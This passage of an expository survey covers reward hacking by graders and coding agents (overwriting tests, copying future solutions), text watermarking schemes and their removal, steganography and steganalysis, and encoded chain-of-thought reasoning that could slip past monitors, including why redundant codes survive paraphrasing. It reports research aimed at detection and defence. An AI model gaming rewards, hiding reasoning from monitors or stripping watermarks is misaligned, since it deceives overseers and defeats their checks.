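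Making known changes to a response is more useful here for testing the grader. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations with different amounts of padding and other faults, and counted how often each grader preferred the worse of two. The grader that ignored padding preferred the worse explanation in 20.8% of pairs, while a grader that checked only the final decision preferred it in 50.4%, no better than chance. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted what kind of failure each grader would cause. For instance, the grader that checked only the decision gave nearly every response full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps.

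Programming agents can hack the reward more directly by interfering with the tests. Helff and colleagues mention models that overwrote tests or changed the scoring program. Once the tests pass for any code, renaming variables or rewording the code doesn't change the result. Running the original tests where the agent can't reach them does expose the hack, so here too the outcome depends on what is changed.

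Some hacks produce a correct answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues describe programming agents that looked up future versions of a project and found the solution there. The copied solution is the real one, so it passes any competent set of tests and still works after someone renames its variables. Only removing the future versions from the task would show that the agent couldn't have solved the problem alone.

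Testers may do better with hacks like these by recording what the agent does. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps. Its grader compares every action that changes something with a reference solution. On 450 labeled runs, 99% of those the grader accepted were real successes, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Neither method depends on the hack being fragile, but planted opportunities measure how often a model cheats in general and can't confirm that it cheated in some other way.

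### Using the test as a reward

Once a change exposes a hack, an obvious next step is to reward only answers that still pass after the change. Helff and colleagues tried this by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The copies differed only in their reward. One could earn up to 10 points for passing the original puzzle, and the other could earn up to 10 points for passing the renamed one.

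In the first run, the scores on original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renamed score leveled off, and the gap was about 3.5 points by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Since everything else was the same, the weak grader caused the shortcuts, and the renaming reward prevented them.

The same result also shows why a test becomes less useful as a measurement once it is used as a reward. Training on renamed puzzles favors any answer that survives renaming, including one that lists the trains by description instead of by name. Such an answer scores equally well on both versions of the puzzle, so it doesn't add to the gap. The near-zero gap is good evidence that lists of names disappeared, but it can't show whether other shortcuts replaced them.

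Training on a better reward doesn't necessarily produce a more capable model either. Zhang trained one copy of a small programming model on the original tests and another on the larger set. The larger set removed 8.37 points of undeserved reward, but the copy trained on it scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks. A lead of more than 0.75 points is unlikely, according to Zhang's statistical analysis. These were short runs with small models, and the false passes came mostly from mistakes the model was already making.

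The outcome could be worse if the reward depends on a symptom of hacking rather than on the answer itself. Cheng (2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the card, the model then mentioned hacking less often, but its solutions showed more signs of it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect something similar if developers penalize high TRACE scores. A model could learn to give wrong answers whenever its reasoning is cut short and to use the leaked answer only at the end. It would then get a low TRACE score while cheating just as much, though they haven't tested this.

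Renaming is harder to get around in this way because the reward applies to the answer. A list of names can't pass on the renamed puzzle, however the model presents or explains it. To find out whether the model has learned other shortcuts instead, a tester needs a change that wasn't used in training, such as new trains that follow the same rule.

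## Watermarks in generated text

A reward-hacked answer scores well because of an unintended flaw in the grader. A *watermark* also raises a score, but the developer chose that score on purpose. The model slightly favors words that a secret key selects, and a detector with the same key later counts them. Watermarked text is therefore mildly optimized, much like text sampled at a low temperature. Designers want the score to survive editing and may also want the mark to be unnoticeable without the key, but a scheme can achieve either goal without the other.

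### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, presented one of the best-known schemes. Before each new token, the software does the following:

1. Combine the previous token with the secret key to seed a random number generator. The same token and key always give the same seed.
2. Use the generator to put a share γ of the vocabulary on a "green list" and the rest on a "red list".
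3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token, then sample as usual.

Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 60%, "large" 30% and "vast" 10%, and only "large" is green. With δ = 2, the probability of "large" rises to 76%. The mark has little effect when the model is nearly certain. A token with a probability of 99.9% stays above 99% even if it is red and all the others are green.

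The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It reconstructs the lists, counts the green tokens *G* among all *T* tokens, and computes

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The score *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the count expected in text written without the key. If half the vocabulary is green and 150 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is (150 − 100)/√50, or about 7.1. A threshold of 4 gives a theoretical false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

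With these settings and δ = 2, 200-token news passages from a small model contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector identified 98.4% of the passages. In most of those the detector missed, the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing memorized text.

The real false positive rate can be higher than the theoretical one. A word pair has the same color every time it occurs, so human-written text that keeps repeating a green pair gets a misleadingly high score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the formula is an approximation and that detectors based on it raise more false alarms than it predicts.

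### How the mark fades

Suppose an editor without the key replaces 30% of the 200 tokens at random. On average, 105 of the 140 remaining tokens are green, and 30 of the 60 new tokens are green by chance. The total is 135, so *z* falls to about 4.9.

Each replacement also changes the green list for the next token, so a token still counts as evidence only if both it and the token before it are unchanged. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which lowers *z* to about 3.5, below the threshold. A longer text can make up for the loss, because *z* grows with the square root of the length. With the same share of green tokens, a text of about 270 tokens would still have an average *z* of 4 after this editing.

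One small change can alter how a model classifies an adversarial image that lies just past a decision boundary. The watermark's score, by contrast, sums many small pieces of evidence, and each edit removes only one or two of them. The detector's result still changes at a threshold, but a text with a *z* of 7 starts far above it.

Some schemes use several preceding tokens, instead of one, to choose the favored tokens. If a scheme uses *h* preceding tokens, scattered edits to a share *f* of the text leave about (1 − *f*)^(*h* + 1) of the original *z*. The table shows the average result for the 200-token example.

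| Tokens replaced | *z* with *h* = 1 | *z* with *h* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10%, scattered | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 30%, scattered | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 30%, in one block | 4.9 | 4.8 |

A block of edits damages a watermark much less than scattered edits do, because it spoils only the few tokens that follow it. For the same reason, random character swaps broke jailbreak suffixes more often than a continuous patch did.

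An editor who knows the key can weaken the watermark more by choosing red replacements that also turn the next token red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a strict version of the scheme that never uses red tokens. If such an editor changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text, 600 green tokens remain and *z* is still 6.3. To remove the watermark from a long text, the editor has to change roughly a quarter of the tokens.

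### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses a tournament instead of adding a constant to the logits. Each candidate token gets a value of 0 or 1, determined by a secret key and the preceding tokens. In the simplest version, the model draws two candidates according to its usual probabilities. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and ties are broken at random. If tokens with a 1 make up half of the total probability, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, which gives 150 out of 200 tokens, as in the example above. Stronger versions use more keys, with one round for each. The detector averages the values over the text.

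The key is as likely to raise a word's probability as to lower it, so each word keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. In this setting, a single marked response has the same distribution as an unmarked one, so no test can detect the mark from that response alone without the key. DetectGPT might still recognize that a model wrote it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that SynthID-Text also has a setting that gives up this property for a stronger signal.

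Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. EU rules that took effect on August 2, 2026 require AI providers to make generated content detectable, and about 190 organizations have signed the accompanying code of practice. Anthropic explained in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that new Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists many older models as marked too. The detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

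Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Nemecek and colleagues find this consistent with research on open models, in which paraphrase and translation made watermarks much harder to detect. But they point out that outsiders can't check how the deployed versions perform. A tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark received more than ten thousand stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

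Nemecek and colleagues also tested the open-source version on two open models. In prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random seed did. In code, detection was close to chance, and the share of correct programs fell by three percentage points on one model. Code often has to be exact, which leaves few choices that the key can determine.

A detected mark shows that Claude chose some of the words, not that it wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press release that a person drafts and Claude cleans up.

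### Searching for the mark without the key

An outsider can't run a perturbation test on the watermark score, because computing the score requires the key. Someone who can query the model can instead change the prompt and look for preferences that ordinary language use doesn't explain. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) develops such tests for three families of watermarks.

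In the test for green lists, the model must complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The model repeats the sentence before choosing, so its choice comes right after the digits. The digits determine which fruits are green, and the verb is too far back to affect this. Gloaguen and colleagues combined ten verbs with nine digits and collected 100 answers for each combination.

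They then flagged the combinations in which the model's favorite fruit was unusually common or rare for that verb. If one digit is flagged with eight of the ten verbs and another with none, the test statistic is 8. Shuffling the 90 results thousands of times shows how often a statistic that high occurs by chance.

The second family of watermarks reuses a fixed sequence of random numbers, starting at a random point each time, so the model eventually repeats itself. With a sequence of 256 numbers, 1,000 requests for a story yield only about 251 different openings, whereas an unmarked model would write 1,000. The third family switches the watermark off when a context recurs, so the test for it compares the model's choices in new and repeated contexts.

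On open models, the median result of each test was significant only when the model carried the kind of watermark the test targets. The most expensive test cost less than $3. None of the tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but nobody had said these models carried one.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried the green-list test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text also switches off in repeated contexts. If the software counts the prompt as part of the history, digits copied from the prompt are a repeated context, so the model chooses the fruit without the watermark. When Desyatirikov counted the prompt as part of the history in an open model, the test statistic fell from 9 to 1, the same as without a watermark.

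He then showed Claude 40-digit numbers with spaces between the digits and asked it to write them without spaces, which creates a new context. The numbers differed only in the last digit. Depending on that digit, the average share of answers naming the favorite fruit varied by 57 percentage points for Fable, compared with 12 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, both unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals depended on the last digit, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. The share also varied by 59 points for an unmarked open model given the same kind of prompt.

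Better evidence came after Anthropic added the watermark to Sonnet 5. The model's variation on the same prompts rose from 12 to 47 points, with no refusals and in a pattern close to Fable's. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no effect, although Anthropic listed it as marked by then. Comparing one model before and after marking rules out most other explanations, but outsiders can rarely make that comparison.

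### Pseudorandom codes

Green-list watermarks trade secrecy against robustness. If the list depends on only a few preceding tokens, the watermark is robust to edits, but the same sequences soon recur and reveal which tokens are green. Using more preceding tokens hides this pattern, but each edit then disrupts the watermark in more tokens. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, designed a watermark that avoids this tradeoff.

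Ordinary sampling uses random numbers. Christ and Gunn replace them with bits that look random to anyone without the key but contain a hidden redundancy. Suppose each token is a single bit and the model gives 1 a probability of 30%. If the code's bit is 1, the software outputs 1 with a probability of 60%, and if the code's bit is 0, it outputs 0. The overall probability of outputting 1 is still 30%, but the text partly reproduces the code.

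The redundancy consists of *parity checks*. The secret key lists many small groups of positions, and in each group the code has an even number of ones. The encoder flips some bits at random to hide this pattern. The detector counts how many groups in the text still have an even number of ones. In unrelated text, about half of the groups do.

If each bit is wrong with probability *q*, a group of *t* bits passes its check with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2*q*)^*t*. With eight bits per group and 10% errors, the probability is 58.4%. Out of 1,000 checks, 584 pass on average, about 5.3 standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. With 20% errors, only 508 pass on average, and the detector needs a much longer text.

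Smaller groups would withstand more errors, but an attacker could then find them by trying every group. Christ and Gunn therefore let the group size grow in proportion to the logarithm of the code's length. They proved that in long enough texts with enough free choices, the mark survives random substitutions at any constant rate below one half. It also survives random deletions at any constant rate below one if the text doesn't repeat itself too much. If certain problems are hard to solve, even someone who sees many marked responses can't feasibly distinguish them from unmarked ones.

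Christ and Gunn's proof relies mainly on the difficulty of *learning parity with noise* (LPN), the problem of telling noisy sums of secret bits from random bits. The proof assumes either that no algorithm can solve LPN in about 2^√*n* steps, where *n* is the size of the problem, or that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve LPN or a related problem, planted XOR. They had to correct the first version of their paper because it used planted XOR with settings for which the assumption is false.

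*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that any undetectable and robust watermark requires a pseudorandom code. It also points out that watermarks need a stronger form of robustness against attackers who can query the detector, as they could if detectors become public.

Real editors don't make changes at random either. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) presents codes that tolerate non-random insertions, deletions and substitutions. These codes depend on the "permuted codes" conjecture, which *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) describes as less standard.

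### The assumptions after the breakthroughs of 2026

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. This doesn't refute either of Christ and Gunn's assumptions. A subexponential algorithm for LPN was known long before. *A Non-heuristic Approach to Time-space Tradeoffs and Optimizations for BKW* (Liu and Yu, 2022) credits it to Blum, Kalai and Wasserman. The algorithm takes roughly 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps. For *n* = 1,000,000, the exponent is about 50,000, and an attack would have to reduce it to about 1,000 to break the first assumption.

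The new 3-SAT algorithms are also only slightly faster than exponential, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the algorithms don't reduce the exponent by a fixed power, such as from *n* to √*n*. Translating LPN into 3-SAT and running them therefore wouldn't break the first assumption or the weaker second one, which only rules out polynomial time.

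Anthropic also published a quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as impractical even on a large quantum computer, and *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that it doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. The algorithm doesn't carry over directly to Christ and Gunn's random binary codes, which lack the special algebraic structure of the lattices it applies to.

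Poor implementation is a more immediate risk. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) describes attacks that detect or remove such marks, and suggests safer parameters and a better way to generate keys.

### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no watermark can withstand every attacker with realistic computing power, under assumptions that they consider natural. A *strong* watermark would be one that such an attacker can't remove without seriously damaging the text. In outline, the argument has four premises:

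1. **Most good answers are unmarked.** Otherwise, the detector would flag good answers that have nothing to do with the key.
2. **The attacker can judge quality.** Given an edited answer, the attacker can tell whether it is still good.
3. **Small changes often preserve quality.** The attacker can make random edits and discard those that do damage.
4. **Repeated changes can lead anywhere.** After enough accepted edits, the text is close to a random choice from all good answers, whatever the starting point was.

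The final text is then almost certainly unmarked, and the attacker never needed the key. In the green-list example, each round of scattered changes to 30% of the tokens roughly halves *z*, from 7.1 to 3.5, then 1.7, then 0.8. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues tried the attack on several existing watermarks for text and images and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Word-by-word edits may never turn one good plot for a novel into another, because the versions in between make no sense. A watermark in the plot could then survive any amount of rewording. This objection doesn't help the defender when the premise fails because an answer has few good alternatives, as with a short fact, since such an answer has little room for a watermark.

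The second and third premises require a capable attacker, but an attacker who can write an equally good text has no need to remove a watermark. The argument therefore matters most when judging and editing text are easier than writing it. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

Christ and Gunn's theorems don't contradict this result, because they apply only when the editor changes a limited amount of the text. A weaker mark can still identify text from people who make no effort to hide its origin. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, accept that strong watermarking is impossible and propose that providers instead certify and regularly recheck how well their detectors perform.

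### Marks that are meant to break

A *fragile watermark* is designed to break when someone alters the content, which reveals the tampering. For example, a camera could compute a checksum from a photo and a secret key and hide it in the lowest bits of some pixel values. If someone alters the photo, the checksum no longer matches. With a 32-bit checksum, an altered photo would pass by chance only about once in four billion tries. Harmless compression also breaks the watermark, so *semi-fragile* watermarks are designed to tolerate certain changes. A perturbation test that used this checksum as its score would find extreme fragility in an authentic photo.

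Robust watermarks can't detect tampering in this way. If someone replaces five scattered tokens in the 200-token example, *z* falls only from 7.1 to about 6.7. The detector would still attribute the text to the model, even if one of the new tokens were a "not" that reversed the meaning.

Digital signatures avoid this problem because any change to the signed content invalidates them. Claude attaches a signed note to the images it produces, but taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can remove it. Christ and Gunn combine both kinds of protection in a single text. Someone with a secret key can detect the robust mark after the text is edited, and anyone can use a public procedure to identify passages that the model produced. Forging a passage that passes this procedure is infeasible.

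## Hidden messages in images and text

A watermark lets someone with the key check only whether a particular model helped write a text. *Steganography* hides a longer message in ordinary-looking content, and it works only if nobody else suspects that the message exists. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide its existence. The innocent picture or text is the *cover*, the hidden message is the *payload*, and *steganalysis* is the attempt to detect payloads.

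An image with a hidden message isn't optimized in the usual sense, because no search picked it for a high score. Perturbation tests still worked very well against early steganography software.

### Two ways to flip a bit

A grayscale image stores each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. The lowest bit decides whether the number is even or odd, and changing it alters the brightness by 1, which is too little to see. Around 2001, most available programs hid messages by overwriting the lowest bits of some pixels. These bits already look random in most photos, so looking at them alone reveals little.

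*Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images* (Fridrich, Goljan and Du, 2001) introduced RS analysis, which tests how the lowest bits fit the rest of the picture. It divides the image into small groups, for example four neighboring pixels in a row, and measures each group's roughness as the sum of the differences between neighbors. It then changes the two middle pixels in two separate ways. The *pair flip* swaps the values 100 and 101, 102 and 103, and so on, while the *shifted flip* swaps 99 and 100, 101 and 102, and so on.

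Here is one group before and after a payload has changed its two middle pixels:

| Group | Roughness | After the pair flip | After the shifted flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 100, 100, 101, 101 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| With payload: 100, 101, 100, 101 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Both flips make the original group rougher. When the group carries the payload, the pair flip makes it smoother, while the shifted flip still makes it rougher. Overwriting the lowest bit can only move a pixel within a pair such as 100 and 101. The pair flip moves pixels within the same pairs, so it can undo the payload's changes. The shifted flip moves pixels out of their pairs and adds to the disturbance.

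Fridrich and colleagues call a group *regular* if a flip makes it rougher and *singular* if a flip makes it smoother. In an untouched photo, regular groups outnumber singular ones by about the same margin under both flips, because natural scenes don't favor pairs that begin with an even number. Once a payload of random bits has replaced all the lowest bits, the pair flip produces about as many singular groups as regular ones, while the surplus of regular groups under the shifted flip is larger than in the untouched photo.

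The test therefore compares two perturbations of the same picture, so each picture serves as its own control. The noise tests for adversarial images had to compare a picture with a threshold taken from other pictures, which vary a good deal.

### From group counts to message length

Suppose the payload occupies a share *p* of the pixels. About half of these already have the right lowest bit by chance, so embedding changes *p*/2 of the pixels. Let *D* be the share of regular groups minus the share of singular groups under the pair flip, and *E* the same difference under the shifted flip. In a clean picture, *D* and *E* are equal.

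The tester doesn't have the clean picture but can work out how far the suspicious image is from it. Flipping every lowest bit in the suspicious image changes the share of altered pixels from *p*/2 to 1 − *p*/2, which gives a second measurement of *D* and *E*. In the experiments, *E* followed nearly a straight line as more bits flipped, while *D* followed a parabola that reached zero when half of the bits had flipped. The tester finds the distance from the clean picture by extending the two curves back to the point where they meet.

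Put the suspicious image at *x* = 0 and the fully flipped one at *x* = 1, and mark the measurements with 0 and 1 accordingly. The curves meet where

2(*D*₁ + *D*₀)*x*² + (*E*₀ − *E*₁ − *D*₁ − 3*D*₀)*x* + *D*₀ − *E*₀ = 0

The tester takes the root closer to zero and computes *p* = *x*/(*x* − ½). For example, if *D*₀ = 0.192, *E*₀ = 0.320, *D*₁ = 0.192 and *E*₁ = 0.480, the equation becomes 0.768*x*² − 0.928*x* − 0.128 = 0, and the root closer to zero is −0.125. That gives *p* = −0.125/−0.625 = 0.2, so the payload occupies 20% of the pixels.

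The estimates were accurate. Fridrich and colleagues used three existing programs to hide a message that took up 5% of a color photo's capacity. The message should have changed about 2.5% of the lowest bits, and the estimates ranged from 2.4% to 2.9%. On 331 unaltered grayscale photos, the estimates scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5%. This scatter limits how short a message the test can find. The researchers put the limit for high-quality images at 0.005 bits per pixel, or 5,000 bits in a grayscale picture of a million pixels.

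### Estimating the missing cover

A JPEG file stores an image as rounded numbers, called coefficients, that describe the patterns in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A sender can hide a payload in these coefficients. A tester usually can't compare them with those of the original cover, because only the sender has the cover.

*Calibration* estimates the statistics of the cover from the file being tested. The tester decompresses the picture, crops a few pixels from each side and compresses it again. The scene hardly changes, but the new blocks cut across the old ones, so the payload's changes to individual coefficients no longer match individual coefficients in the new file. The new file's statistics are then close to those of the unaltered cover.

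Suppose a program hides messages in a way that turns some nonzero coefficients into zeros. The suspicious file has 47,500 nonzero coefficients, and the recompressed copy has 50,000 after a correction for its smaller size. About 5% have disappeared, and a tester who knows how the program works can calculate the message length from this figure. This is the general perturbation test with a single copy, except that the copy serves as a natural reference.

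RS analysis and calibration both depend on knowing what embedding does to a picture, and a small change in the embedding defeats the simplest form of RS analysis. If a program randomly raises or lowers a pixel's value by 1 instead of overwriting its lowest bit, 100 can become 99 as well as 101. The changes no longer stay within fixed pairs, and the difference between the two flips largely disappears. Ker, in *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images*, describes this embedding as much harder to detect. He got reliable results by calibrating an existing statistic with a shrunken copy of the picture, so a reference made from the image itself was still useful.

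Calibration fails if the embedding preserves the statistic that the tester compares. For instance, if a program restores the original number of nonzero coefficients, the suspicious file and its cropped copy will have the same count. Researchers responded by training classifiers on many statistics at once, such as how the differences between neighboring pixels follow one another. In *Statistically Undetectable JPEG Steganography*, Fridrich, Pevný and Kodovský asked how large a payload could be before the best detectors of the time would find it. The answer depends on the detectors as well as the pictures.

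### Fragile to the reader, unchanged to everyone else

Saving a photo again with stronger compression can destroy a message hidden in its lowest bits, even though the photo looks the same to an outsider. The message is very fragile, but only when scored with the intended reader's key or decoding method.

Hidden messages in text are also fragile. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) points out that paraphrasing or reformatting a text can destroy a hidden message while keeping the apparent meaning. An outsider can therefore perturb text as a defense and remove many hidden messages, but this doesn't reveal whether the text contained any.

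RS analysis works because embedding a message leaves a second kind of fragility, in the picture's roughness, that anybody can measure. The analysis can detect that a message is present but doesn't recover it. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, treating statistical anomalies as only indirect evidence of a hidden message and recovery of the payload as direct evidence.

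### When the distributions are equal

In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed a definition of security that covers every possible statistical test. Let *C* be the probability distribution of ordinary covers and *S* the distribution of content with payloads. A system is *ε-secure* if the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(*C*, *S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) · ln [*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*)]

is below ε, and *perfectly secure* if it is zero. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

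A perturbation test uses only the content, some random numbers and a scoring model. If content has the same distribution with and without a payload, the test's results do too, whatever perturbation or score the tester picks. The test then flags both kinds equally often and has an AUROC of 0.5. A small divergence ε between the two distributions also limits detection. By a standard inequality, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most √(ε/2), which is one percentage point when ε = 0.0002. But the divergences of independent messages add up, so for someone who collects 10,000 such messages from the same sender, the bound rises to 100 percentage points and no longer limits detection.

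Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, showed how to reach a divergence of zero with a language model as the source of covers. The sender first encrypts the message, which turns it into bits that look uniformly random. The next step is a *coupling*, a table of joint probabilities whose row totals match one distribution and whose column totals match another. Take one encrypted bit, and a model that gives "big", "large" and "vast" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%:

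| Encrypted bit | "big" | "large" | "vast" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Total | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |

To send a 0, the software always writes "big". To send a 1, it writes "big" 20% of the time, "large" 60% and "vast" 20%. Since 0 and 1 are equally likely, an outsider sees each word exactly as often as the model would have written it without a hidden message. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that this approach works in general, and that every perfectly secure method is equivalent to a coupling.

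Many tables have the right totals, but some convey more information than others. If "vast" stood for 0 instead of 1, the word would convey 0.45 bits on average, compared with 0.61 for the table above. The information equals the entropy of the bit plus the entropy of the word, minus the entropy of the table. The totals fix the first two, so the best table is the one with the lowest entropy, a *minimum-entropy coupling*. In the table above, "big" means 0 only five times out of six, so the recipient needs later words to resolve the remaining doubt.

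Finding the table with the lowest entropy is computationally hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of that minimum and keep the totals exact. In tests with models for text, speech and images, the measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding errors. Two of the three earlier methods consistently had divergences many orders of magnitude larger. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the method still makes occasional bit errors and is too slow for practical use with a full-size vocabulary.

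As with SynthID-Text, the guarantee is only that the text is indistinguishable from ordinary samples of that model, so someone who normally writes their own emails would stand out by sending sampled ones. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) objects that formal models require knowing exactly how plausible every possible text is, which nobody knows for human writing. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a method that is perfectly secure without knowledge of the distribution, but only if each symbol of the cover depends on a limited number of earlier ones.

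Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also assume that the text arrives unchanged. If an editor replaces "big" with "large", the reader gets misleading evidence about the hidden bit, and the edit also changes the model's probabilities for every later word. A single edit can therefore break the hidden message, even though no outside test can detect it. Watermarks based on pseudorandom codes are also undetectable but tolerate many edits, so undetectability doesn't require this fragility.

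### Paraphrasing a model's reasoning

Language models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*. Developers read this text to monitor what a model is doing. That monitoring would fail if the model hid some of its steps in its choice of words, a possibility known as *encoded reasoning*. The model would be both the sender and the intended reader of the hidden message, because it uses the text to work out its answer. A tester can therefore check whether the message is fragile without decoding it, by rewording the reasoning and seeing whether the answers get worse.

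Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran this test on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

1. The model writes its reasoning for a question.
2. The same model paraphrases the beginning of that reasoning. It doesn't see the question at this stage, so it has no reason to steer the text toward the right answer.
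3. The model sees the question again, continues from the paraphrase and then answers.

Lanham and colleagues didn't paraphrase the whole text because the last sentences usually state the answer. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all tasks, which suggests that the exact wording didn't matter.

However, the evidence comes mostly from one task. On algebra problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, so a paraphrase that destroyed hidden steps could have lowered it by up to 15 points. On the other seven tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by less than 5 points or lowered it, so there was little or no gain for a paraphrase to remove.

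*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) showed that a model can be trained to encode its reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's task was to agree with the user's politics, which it had to infer from the user's birth year and opinion of the president elected when the user was a certain age. One version learned to open its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for an election year. It matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a version that answered directly. Opening with one of the 18 sentences at random didn't help, so the improvement came from the code. In two of the six training runs, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately.

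They then measured how much hidden information gets through a paraphrase. They built several encoders themselves, rather than waiting for a model to invent a code, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the results. If a 30-bit message survives intact in 5% of the texts and is completely scrambled in the rest, the hidden information under their formula is about 1.2 bits per text. Paraphrasing almost always brought the figure below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte.

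That limit holds for the codes tested and for text that a weaker model can reword well. A paraphraser may keep an unusual example because it can't generate another, or keep the order of two steps in a program because it can't determine whether swapping them is safe. Any information hidden in those choices then survives the paraphrasing. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality ratings of answers to open-ended questions.

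### What a drop can mean

Accuracy can fall after a paraphrase even if the original text contained no hidden code. The paraphraser may have dropped a number or blurred a condition that the answer depends on. The model may also perform worse when given reasoning in a style it never writes. Or the paraphrase may have changed wording that was useful for ordinary reasons, such as consistent variable names.

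Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, tested the idea on models with a known code. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model, on reasoning in which a fixed codebook had replaced numbers and technical terms. Their score compares the probability of the model's answer before the paraphrase, *p*, with the probability afterwards, *p*′:

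(ln *p*′ − ln *p*) / −(ln *p*′ + ln *p*)

The score is zero if the paraphrase makes no difference and approaches −1 if the answer becomes very unlikely. It moved in the expected direction on all three tasks, compared with a model trained on normal reasoning. But the signal was clearest early in training and faded later, most visibly on a task about finding the largest island on a grid. A tester who checked only the final model could have missed much of the signal.

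The formula can also exaggerate harmless changes. If the probability falls from 90% to 50%, the score is −0.74. If it falls from 99.9% to 99%, the score is −0.82, even though the model still gives the same answer almost every time. The score depends only on the ratio of the probabilities' logarithms, which can be large even when both probabilities are close to 1. Liu and colleagues also warn that some interventions on the reasoning, such as removing it, can push a model away from the kind of text it was trained on and so produce what looks like a real problem.

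Testing a second model can help show why a model's accuracy falls when its reasoning is paraphrased. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) defines a *steganographic gap*, which compares how useful a text is to those who can decode hidden content and to those who can't. A tester could make a similar comparison by giving the original text and the paraphrase to an unrelated model. Suppose the original model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% after the paraphrase. If the unrelated model's accuracy falls from 85% to 66%, the paraphrase probably damaged the visible reasoning. If it stays at 85%, the lost information was useful mainly to the original model. A hidden code would explain that, but so would the original model being unusually sensitive to unfamiliar wording.

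### Why a code can survive

If paraphrasing the reasoning doesn't lower accuracy, the reasoning may still contain a code, because a sender can repeat information. Suppose each word choice carries one bit, and a paraphrase leaves it correct 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance. If 101 choices carry the same bit, the majority is still correct about 98% of the time. The model's answers would hardly change, so the test would not detect the code.

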